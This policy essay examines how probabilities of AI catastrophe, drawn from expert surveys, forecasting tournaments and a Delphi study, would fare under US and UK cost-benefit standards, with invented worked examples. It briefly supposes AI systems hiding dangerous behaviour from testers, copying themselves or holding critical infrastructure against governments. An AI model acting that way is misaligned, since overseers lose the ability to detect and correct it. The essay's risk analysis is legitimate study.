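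On 23 June 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) issued guidance giving agencies 60 days to report publicly on what they were doing. HHS's *Implementing Gold Standard Science* (2025) and a report from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) both date from the deadline, 22 August. Many other agencies have published theirs, according to a guide by the University of Texas Libraries. These reports show that agencies have adopted the order's vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence of how officials will treat an unlikely scenario in an actual rule.

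Many scientists objected to the order, though few object to reproducibility or openness themselves. In *Fool's Gold*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Ellickson (2025) calls the order's premise dubious and argues that the order will not improve the science behind federal policy. The order begins by claiming that public confidence in scientists has fallen significantly over five years. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, replies in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that trust was still below its pre-pandemic level but had begun to rise again.

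Marlo Lewis, a senior fellow at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, welcomes the order as a "sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. Some of the criticism has been aimed at scientists. *White House issues guidance on controversial 'Gold Standard Science'*, from the publishers' association STM, lists an article by H. Holden Thorp, editor of the *Science* journals, who in its title partly blames "sluggishness and defensiveness" for the order.

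## Existing estimates of AI catastrophe against these standards

An agency that wanted a probability of AI catastrophe could choose from dozens of published figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview, lists estimates from under 0.01 per cent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). It also notes that people mean different things by "doom", such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Many of the figures are one person's opinion with no method behind it. A few come from organised studies, which are more likely to meet the standards for expert elicitation and information quality.

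### The main studies

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2016 it asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants. Respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each was randomly shown one of three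 versions of the question. One covered all future AI advances, another only a failure to control AI systems, and the third only the next 100 years.

AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median a long way. With the three versions combined, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, barely enough to make that the median, and a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

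The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. The specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters at about 0.4 per cent. Exchanging arguments did little to close the gap between the two groups.

MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a Delphi study in June 2026. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and judged that 18 of those risks were more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

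| Study | Event | Period | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2016 | "Extremely bad" result of high-level machine intelligence | Long run | 352 researchers | Median 5% |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 1,321 researchers for this version | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Researcher survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
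| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Specialists and superforecasters | Medians about 3% and 0.4% |
| MIT Delphi study, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | 272 experts | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### What the probabilities refer to

An elicitation question needs to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. The tournament's question about extinction comes close, although a clairvoyant might still ask how directly AI had to be responsible. The term "severe disempowerment" is less clear. AI Impacts chose it to include any outcome that amounted to the end of humanity, and acknowledges that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments.

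Whether an estimate refers to extinction or permanent disempowerment matters for a regulatory analysis because an agency has a standard value for preventing a death but none for preventing disempowerment. If extinction accounts for half of a 10 per cent estimate, the agency can put a money value on those deaths but has to describe the rest in words.

The MIT study defines a catastrophe as any of several outcomes, which differ greatly in size. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion loss that also counts as a catastrophe. An agency cannot multiply the probability by either figure without knowing which kind of event the experts had in mind.

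The study's 24 probabilities are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. If they all described the same few events, the chance could be little more than 10 per cent. Two of the listed risks, power centralisation and competitive dynamics, overlap, so an agency should not add up the benefits of reducing each one.

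The period covered matters just as much. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 950 a year, compared with about 1 in 95 a year if spread over a decade. The general question in the researcher survey has no time limit, so an agency would have to choose a period before it could calculate an annual benefit. The version limited to 100 years is more useful for this purpose.

Public statements by people in the industry are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.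 People with similar beliefs could give all three figures, since someone who expects regulation might agree with Williams and still give a much lower overall probability.

Even a carefully run panel's results can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes repeated forecasts about AI. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself, then corrected it after a reader objected. The two can be very different, because if everyone is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose that scenario, the chance that most of the panel will choose it is zero.

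Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That question would suit an agency better than one about disempowerment because it sets a minimum number of deaths.

### Respondents and wording

AI Impacts follows a published rule of selecting people who have written for one of the chosen venues, so nobody can accuse it of favoring people it knows. However, the rule selects for skill in building AI, not skill in judging its long-term effects. It also misses many of the people closest to the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

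Only 10 per cent of the people invited replied in 2024, compared with 15 per cent in 2023, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts tested for this in 2023 by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so replies from people with a strong interest in the subject do not explain the result. But if people who have barely thought about a subject give the same answer as people who have studied it, it is difficult to argue that the answer reflects expertise.

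A self-selected group can give a very different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before the talk began. The changed wording and the time between the surveys may explain part of the difference, but an agency that recruited its panel from volunteers would also risk a result skewed by self-selection.

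Wording also affects the researchers' answers. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general question but 10 per cent for one of the two narrower questions. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so the answers are inconsistent across the group, not for any one person. In the 2024 round, researchers estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but they did not give the automation of every occupation the same chance until 2098, though the two milestones seem almost the same.

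In 2023, Karger and colleagues reported an experiment that found a much larger effect. They gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The probabilities of extinction people gave were almost a million times lower than those from the usual wording. A reduction of that size would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

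AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once and that the lower answers are not necessarily better. It also argues that someone who believed the probability was tiny would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. This is a fair reply about what respondents meant, but it does not show that they had a stable belief to report. An agency would want to try both forms of the question before relying on either. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking researchers about extinction in this way at all.

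*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10 per cent to the AI Impacts question. An outsider with access to the same models could repeat this exercise far more easily than a survey of experts, so it would do well on reproducibility. But the models learned from much the same text, which probably included earlier human estimates, so their agreement adds very little evidence for the 10 per cent figure.

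### Testing forecasters against known answers

None of these studies weights its respondents by their answers to seed questions, as Cooke's method does. The tournament came closest, because its superforecasters had earned that title by predicting accurately on other subjects. Their record is a reason to take their lower estimate seriously only if their skill carries over to AI.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. An agency that weighted forecasters by these results would give more weight to the specialists, and would probably get a higher probability of catastrophe.

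Accurate forecasts of how fast AI will improve do not show that a person can also accurately forecast whether it will kill anyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also compares forecasts with outcomes. Such comparisons could supply seed questions for a formal elicitation, though mainly for the early steps of a risk model.

The MIT estimates will be easier to check, because their deadline is close and their threshold is low. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of reaching the deadline without a catastrophe would be only 15 per cent. A few years without a catastrophe would therefore count against the estimates, though not decisively, since the risks overlap.

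### Reasons, interests and peer review

A reviewer also needs to know why the experts gave the numbers they did. The Delphi study is stronger on this point than the researcher survey, because its participants saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. AI Impacts asked only a random subset of its respondents to explain particular answers in writing. It also tested its questions beforehand by having people think aloud as they answered. Those tests help show how people understood the wording, but not why 1,580 others chose their figures. Neither method is as thorough as the EPA's eight-hour interviews about fine particles.

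Conflicts of interest are difficult to assess in a large survey. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders, since money for this work has been easy to find and much of it goes to respondents. The respondents' interests matter more. People who work for AI companies might play down a danger that could lead to regulation, or exaggerate the power of their products. In 2023, the median estimates of researchers in industry and in universities were both at least 5 per cent, which suggests employment does not explain the result. An agency would still have to ask each member of a smaller panel about their financial interests.

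The researcher survey does best on peer review. A journal has published both the 2016 and 2023 rounds. This would help an agency show that the survey was sound, but an official assessment that combined it with other evidence would still need its own review.

An agency that uses an existing survey also avoids the approval it would need under the Paperwork Reduction Act to run its own, but it has to accept the questions as they are.

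By these standards, the researcher survey is good evidence of what a large group of AI researchers will say when asked, but much weaker evidence of the probability of catastrophe. The tournament defined its event more clearly and used forecasters with a tested record, and the Delphi study gives better access to participants' reasons, but neither has everything an influential estimate should have.

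### The change in probability

A rule's benefit depends on how far it lowers the probability of catastrophe, so even a perfect estimate of the total probability would not be enough to calculate that benefit. Almost none of these studies addresses how far a rule would lower the probability.

Suppose an agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a century, or about 1 in 950 a year. A rule that removed a tenth of this risk would reduce the annual probability by about 1 in 9,500, while a rule that removed a thousandth would reduce it by about 1 in 950,000. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these figures, and the uncertainty about the rule's effect could easily be larger than the uncertainty about the total risk.

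The MIT study partly meets this requirement. Its experts also estimated the risks assuming that cost-effective mitigations were in place. Every estimate fell, but IDM reports that five of the risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The difference between the two sets of estimates is the kind of quantity an agency needs, but it reflects a whole package of measures, and the agency would have to work out how much of it came from its own rule. Williams's 70 per cent could be useful in the same way if he also gave a figure for a world with regulation.

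Researchers have begun to build structured risk models for harms such as AI-assisted cyber attacks, and these models can estimate the change directly. An analyst divides an attack into steps, asks experts for the probability of each, and repeats the calculation with AI assistance and with a safeguard. The following figures are invented. They describe criminals who try to cause long power cuts, and a rule that makes AI developers block help with one step of the attack.

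| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Chance of breaking into the network | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching the control system | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of then causing a long power cut | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected power cuts a year | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The rule prevents 0.6 power cuts a year, and an agency could use that number directly in a benefit-cost analysis. A reviewer can also see which assumptions to challenge. For example, if half the criminals switched to an AI system the rule does not cover, the rule would prevent only 0.3 power cuts a year.

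This method works best when records already exist for some of the steps, as they did for the parts of a nuclear reactor. For cyber attacks, security firms can count break-ins, and testers can measure whether an AI system helps people get past a particular defence. A model of human extinction would include steps that nobody has ever observed, such as an AI system keeping control of critical infrastructure while governments tried to take it back. Experts could still give each step a probability and produce a table much like the one above, but nearly all of it would be judgement. For now, an agency could defend a structured model of large cyber attacks much more easily than one of extinction. However, it could claim only smaller benefits for a rule on cyber attacks, unless the rule also reduced the extreme risks.

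### Whether policy should rely on these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold a similar view of catastrophes in general. Phillips-Robins quotes them as writing that to describe such events in terms of probabilities "is to mislead ourselves and others". John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937 about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

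The evidence gives this view a good deal of support, since changing the wording of a question may change the answer by a factor of a million. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are compatible if by 10 per cent he means that the danger is too large to ignore. An analyst who enters 10 per cent in a spreadsheet is treating it as a more exact figure, because entering 1 per cent would reduce the estimated benefit to a tenth.

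The usual reply is Phillips-Robins's point that a government's choices imply some probability anyway. AI Impacts calls policy decisions "big bets on guesses about the future" and would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Phillips-Robins adds the Dutch book argument. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a strike next month and a 60 per cent chance of no strike. By her own figures, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a strike, and for another that pays £1 if there isn't. Anyone who sells her both collects £1.20 and pays out £1, whatever happens. She can protect herself from this certain loss only by keeping her probabilities consistent.

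Critics of the betting argument say that a minister could refuse to bet, and Phillips-Robins replies that she cannot refuse to decide. But requiring her probabilities to be consistent is a weak test. A minister who puts the chance of a strike at 1 per cent and the chance of no strike at 99 per cent is as safe from a guaranteed loss as one who puts both at 50 per cent, and the argument cannot show which of them is right.

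The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. It values the survey partly for disproving the claim that nobody working in AI is worried. Phillips-Robins does not want agencies to rely on the numbers alone. Neither position requires an agency to take 10 per cent as its central estimate. Even if the survey is not accurate enough to decide whether a particular rule passes, it can justify paying for a proper study or show that an agency would be unwise to assume the risk is zero.

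The researchers' policy views illustrate how little the probability of catastrophe helps in choosing a policy. In the 2024 round, 34 per cent said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent said slower progress and 29 per cent said the current pace. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. An agency can learn from such answers what researchers want, but not what a rule would achieve.

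Governments have not adopted a probability of AI catastrophe either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research on advanced AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes experts as divided on the likelihood of losing control of AI and gives no official probability of catastrophe. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. An agency could cite it for evidence on what AI systems can do and how safeguards fail, but would need another source for the probability of catastrophe and for how much its rule would change that probability.

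## A worked analysis of an AI safety rule

There is no official probability of AI catastrophe, so an agency would have to supply its own. The US rule below and all its figures are invented, but they show how much the analysis depends on the probability the agency chooses.

### The rule and its break-even probability

Suppose an agency proposes a rule requiring AI developers to test their most capable systems for dangerous behaviour and fix what they find before release. The rule would cost $1.2 billion a year. It would reduce the annual probability of a catastrophe that kills one million US residents by 5 per cent of its current value, whatever that is. The agency values each death at $13 million, so the loss would be $13 trillion.

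If p is the annual probability of the catastrophe without the rule, then

expected annual benefit = 5% × p × $13 trillion = p × $650 billion

The rule breaks even when p is $1.2 billion ÷ $650 billion, or about 0.18 per cent. That is roughly 1 in 540 a year, or a 17 per cent chance over a century.

Whether an expert's "10 per cent" supports the rule therefore depends on the period she has in mind. If she means over a century, the expected benefit is $0.7 billion a year and the rule fails, but if she means over a decade, it is $6.8 billion a year and the rule passes.

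### A distribution for the probability

The agency's analyst does not know p, so she gives it a distribution. After consulting experts, she puts the median at 0.02 per cent a year, or 1 in 5,000, and the 95th percentile at 1 per cent. She chooses a lognormal distribution because the experts' answers differ by orders of magnitude. The 95th percentile is 50 times the median, so the log standard deviation is ln(50) ÷ 1.645 = 2.38.

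The mean of a lognormal curve is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.02 per cent × 16.9 = 0.34 per cent. The curve has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so she sets any draw above 100 per cent to 100 per cent. This lowers the mean to 0.32 per cent.

A colleague accepts the median but thinks the 95th percentile should be 0.5 per cent.

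| | 95th percentile of 1% | 95th percentile of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Median annual probability | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Mean annual probability | 0.32% | 0.14% |
| Benefit at the median | $0.13 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Expected benefit | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Expected benefit minus cost | +$0.9 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Draws in which the rule fails | 82% | 87% |

The rule passes with the analyst's distribution but fails with her colleague's. Both think the catastrophe is probably very unlikely, and disagree only about how high the probability might be if they are wrong. The break-even point is a 95th percentile of about 0.65 per cent, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show whether the right figure is above or below that.

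The rule passes on expected value even though it fails in 82 per cent of the analyst's draws, because the few draws with a high probability of catastrophe have very large benefits. The highest 5 per cent of draws account for about three quarters of the expected benefit, and the highest 1 per cent for almost half. In that top 1 per cent, the annual probability is above 5 per cent. An official who thought such probabilities absurd could reasonably ask why they should determine whether the rule passes.

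The analyst could respond by lowering the cap, although she has no more evidence for the cap than for the 95th percentile. If she replaced every draw above 10 per cent with 10 per cent, the expected benefit would be $1.6 billion and the rule would still pass. With a cap of 3 per cent, the benefit would fall to about $1.2 billion and the rule would only break even.

She might instead give her own distribution and her colleague's equal weight. The expected benefit is then the average of their two expected benefits, about $1.5 billion, and the rule passes. Equal weighting favours the rule here, though it may look neutral, because the mean of her distribution exceeds the break-even value by more than the mean of her colleague's falls short of it.

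An estimate of the expected benefit from a simulation of 1,000 draws would typically be off by about $0.5 billion, more than half the rule's margin. With 10,000 draws, the typical error would be about $0.15 billion. The means in the table have no such error because the analyst calculated them directly.

### How well the rule works

The analysis so far has treated the 5 per cent reduction in risk as known. Under the analyst's distribution, the expected loss without the rule is about $41 billion a year, so the rule must remove at least 2.9 per cent of the risk for its benefits to cover its costs. If tests caught fewer dangerous systems than the agency hoped and the rule removed only 2 per cent, the expected benefit would be $0.8 billion, less than the rule's cost.

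The analyst could give the reduction a distribution too. If its average were 5 per cent and it were independent of p, the expected benefit would not change. But the reduction and p may well be linked, because catastrophe may be most likely where AI systems are best at hiding dangerous behaviour from the people testing them.

Suppose the rule removes 5 per cent of the risk when the annual probability is below 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent when the probability is higher. The higher probabilities occur in only one draw in twenty, yet the expected benefit falls from $2.1 billion to $0.8 billion. A panel of experts should therefore estimate how well the rule would work if the danger turned out to be high, as well as on average.

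The value per death matters less. If it is $10 million, as in earlier examples, instead of $13 million, the expected benefit is $1.6 billion and the rule still passes.

### What the analyst would report under each text

The same calculation would lead to different reports under each version of Circular A-4 and under the Green Book. The Green Book would not apply to a US rule, but a UK department could propose a similar one. The comparison uses the US figures for simplicity, although a UK department would use its own value for preventing a death.

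| | 2003 Circular A-4 | 2023 Circular A-4 | 2026 Green Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal probability analysis | Compulsory | When feasible and appropriate | Optional |
| Main figures | Mean, median and percentiles of the benefit | Mean or median, where feasible | Central estimate, range and switching values |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral, unless the agency justifies another | Averse, where practicable | For the decision-maker to judge |
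| Likely conclusion | Passes, but the agency must examine the tail | Passes, by almost the same margin | Depends on whether a minister finds 0.18% credible |

The 2003 text, now in force, requires the formal analysis because the cost is $1.2 billion. The agency would report a mean benefit of about $2 billion, a median of about $0.1 billion, and 5th and 95th percentiles of $3 million and $6.5 billion.

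These figures describe the analyst's uncertainty about p. She should also report that, in any one year, the rule has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so it will almost certainly prevent nothing while costing $1.2 billion.

Because a plausible change in the 95th percentile reverses the result, the 2003 text requires the agency to investigate which assumption is better. The agency must also consider waiting for more research. If it could learn the true value of p, it would drop the rule whenever p was below 0.18 per cent. On average, this would save $0.99 billion a year in costs and give up $0.16 billion a year in benefits, so the knowledge would be worth about $0.8 billion a year.

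That is a strong argument for research but a weaker one for delay. If most of the $1.2 billion is running costs, such as testers' pay, the agency can adopt the rule now, pay for the research and repeal the rule if the danger turns out to be small. Waiting would make more sense if most of the cost were irreversible.

Under the 2023 text, the agency could have argued that a formal analysis was not feasible. If it had done one anyway, it would have reached much the same answer.

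The 2023 text's allowance for risk aversion makes little difference here. It would apply only to the survivors' economic losses, not to the deaths. Suppose the catastrophe also cut national consumption by 10 per cent, or $2 trillion, for a year. A risk-neutral analyst would add $0.32 billion to the expected benefit, and one who used OMB's recommended coefficient of 1.4 would add $0.34 billion. Even with the larger figure, the rule would still fail under the colleague's distribution, because the total benefit would be only about $1 billion.

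The Green Book would not require a simulation, but the department would have to correct for optimism bias, which could remove most of the expected net benefit. If it raised the cost by 20 per cent and lowered the expected benefit by 20 per cent, the rule would still pass, but its expected net benefit would fall from $0.9 billion to $0.2 billion a year.

It would also have to report a switching value, and the most useful one is the annual probability of 0.18 per cent. It would then have to discuss how likely that value is, with no past evidence to cite.

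The Treasury's advice on central estimates would be little help. The most likely value of p on the analyst's curve is about 0.00007 per cent, which makes the rule worth less than half a million dollars a year. The P90 is about 0.42 per cent, which makes it worth $2.7 billion a year. The expected value lies between them, and the department would have to justify whichever figure it put first.

At the new headline discount rate of 3 per cent, the rule's net present value over ten years is $7.3 billion under the analyst's distribution and −$2.7 billion under her colleague's. The benefit-cost ratios are 1.7 and 0.7. Since the Treasury tells departments not to rely on threshold ratios, a minister could approve or reject the rule in either case.

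### A cheaper rule and the $1 billion threshold

Suppose a simpler version of the rule works equally well but costs only $100 million a year. Its costs are now below the $1 billion threshold in Circular A-4, so whether a formal analysis is required depends on the benefits. These are $2.1 billion with the analyst's distribution, which makes the analysis compulsory, but $0.9 billion with her colleague's, which does not. An agency that wanted to avoid the analysis could cite the benefit at the median, $0.13 billion.

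To avoid this circularity, a sensible reviewer would ask for the formal analysis whenever a plausible distribution put the rule over $1 billion. Otherwise the agency could avoid the requirement by choosing a distribution with a thin tail, even though the tail is the part that most needs examining.

The analysis matters far more for the expensive rule than for the cheap one, because the two distributions lead to opposite decisions on the expensive rule. The cheap rule breaks even at an annual probability of about 0.015 per cent, which is below the median, and its expected benefits exceed its costs under both distributions.

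### US rules on AI reporting and chip exports

Real AI rules have not come close to this kind of calculation. Phillips-Robins noted in 2022 that hostile AI lacked public valuations. Pandemics and bioterrorist attacks also lacked them. Several later US documents discuss such dangers, but mostly without quantifying them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the closest proposal to the invented rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained very large AI models or owned very large computing clusters. The threshold for a model was 10^26 computing operations in training. The reports would have included the results of safety tests, such as whether a model could help people make biological weapons or could copy itself.

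The bureau classed the proposal as significant under Executive Order 12866. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It explained the benefits at some length, mainly as information the government needed for national defence, but did not put a monetary value on them in the notice.

The bureau could easily have done a break-even calculation. At an assumed $100 an hour, 5,000 hours a year would cost $500,000. If a catastrophe would cost $13 trillion, as in the invented rule, the reports would break even if they lowered its annual probability by 1 in 26 million. The bureau would still have had to explain how the reports would lower the probability, since they help only if the government learns something from them and acts on it.

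The proposal also shows that the circularity is a practical problem. At the time, a rule counted as having a large economic effect if the effect reached $200 million a year. Writing the reports would have cost far less than that. But if a catastrophe would cause a loss of $13 trillion, reducing its probability by 1 in 65,000 would have produced benefits of $200 million. Whether the proposal fell below the threshold therefore depended on a benefit that the bureau had not estimated.

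The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) was a much broader export rule. It expanded controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The bureau wrote that advanced models could lower the barriers to making weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber attacks. It also described possible benefits for healthcare, education and food. An analyst could use this account to decide which outcomes to include in a risk model, but would have to find the probabilities elsewhere.

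Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in its mid-2026 update that the department had still not formally rescinded it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, concerns whether the Congressional Review Act applies to the rescission.

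The official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) marks the original rule as significant and lists the planned rescission as "Other Significant", a category for significant rules that an agency does not expect to reach the monetary threshold for a full analysis. If the controls did lower the chance of a large disaster, removing them would have a cost equal to that benefit. An agency that does not value such a benefit when it makes a rule has no figure for the loss when it rescinds the rule.

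The bureau relaxed another control on 15 January 2026, in a rule significant enough to need OMB review. It used to presume that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but it now considers applications case by case, provided exporters meet conditions such as independent testing of the chips. The bureau gave no figure for the benefits. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, but at its own estimate of 29.7 minutes per application, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours.

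The bureau said this rule was exempt from Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules, because its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". An agency that could make the same claim for the invented AI safety rule would not have to find $1.2 billion of savings elsewhere. The exemption does not depend on the size of the security benefit, so the agency could use it without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but it would still need that estimate for its benefit-cost analysis.

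In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). OMB recorded on its website that the review had ended but gave no reason for the withdrawal.

Agencies sometimes do the economic analysis even when a rule concerns national security. GAO reported that the bureau had analyzed the costs and benefits of a rule on the supply chain for connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside systems. It could presumably attempt a similar analysis for a large AI rule, although the benefits might be harder to estimate.

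### The UK's 2023 impact assessment

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a fuller economic analysis, the *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), alongside a white paper on AI regulation. It compares three policies with doing nothing over ten years, at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent.

| Policy | Cost, £ million | Benefit in money, £ million | Net value, £ million | Expected reduction in harm |
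|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators apply advisory principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| Existing regulators have a duty to consider the principles | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| New central regulator with binding requirements | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

The department preferred the second policy, although every policy has a net cost on these figures and the first has a lower one than the second. It must have given considerable weight to benefits it had not expressed in money, including clearer rules for businesses and less harm to consumers. The high cost of the third policy is consistent with a separate estimate that the consultancy Frontier Economics made for the department, which found that a central AI regulator could cost the UK £3 billion more in AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than changes to existing regulation would.

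The only benefit that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expressed in money was the extra profit AI companies would make if the public trusted AI more. Experts estimated that the preferred policy would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The department assumed that 40 per cent of this would affect how risky people thought AI was, and took from a study of online shopping a figure of 0.12 for the effect on their intention to buy. It then multiplied these by the industry's expected revenue in 2023 and a 10 per cent profit margin:

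0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

A similar calculation for increased data sharing added only £0.1 million. The department acknowledged that it had no data for some inputs, such as the starting level of trust, and that the results were very uncertain.

The department estimated a small benefit to companies but not the main benefit to the public, the reduction in harm, which it called a key reason for regulating. It explained that the risks were numerous, depended on context and often had no published money value. That is a fair explanation, but the department had already used experts' judgement and a borrowed coefficient to estimate the effect of trust. It could also have asked the experts how far each policy would reduce a few well-defined harms and reported a wide range.

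The assessment does illustrate how such an estimate might work. A 2018 study estimated that workplace discrimination cost the UK economy £127 billion. If AI caused 1 per cent of this and regulation reduced the chance of a discriminatory outcome by 10 per cent, the benefit would be £127 million, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rounds to £100 million. Neither percentage is based on evidence. The study was no longer available online, so the department could not say what period the £127 billion covered.

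The £127 million saving has no stated period, which could change the result. If it is a single saving, the preferred policy still has a net cost of more than £200 million. If it is an annual saving, ten years of it are worth about £1.1 billion at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, and the policy has a net benefit of about £700 million.

The table also works as a break-even analysis. The preferred policy is worthwhile if its unvalued benefits exceed £351.1 million over the ten years, or about £42 million a year. It is better than the advisory principles if the duty on regulators adds at least £183.5 million in such benefits. A central regulator would have to add a further £7.2 billion to be better than the preferred policy.

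The assessment's summary lists harm to physical and mental health, discrimination, and loss of privacy among the risks of AI. An analyst could add a catastrophe by starting from the £42 million. Assuming the catastrophe would cost the UK £1 trillion, the preferred policy would break even, even without other benefits, if it lowered the annual probability of the catastrophe by about 1 in 24,000. The sensitivity analysis varied the number of businesses that would act, the number and riskiest categories of their AI systems, and the effect on trust. For a catastrophe, it would also have to vary the probability and the policy's effect on it.
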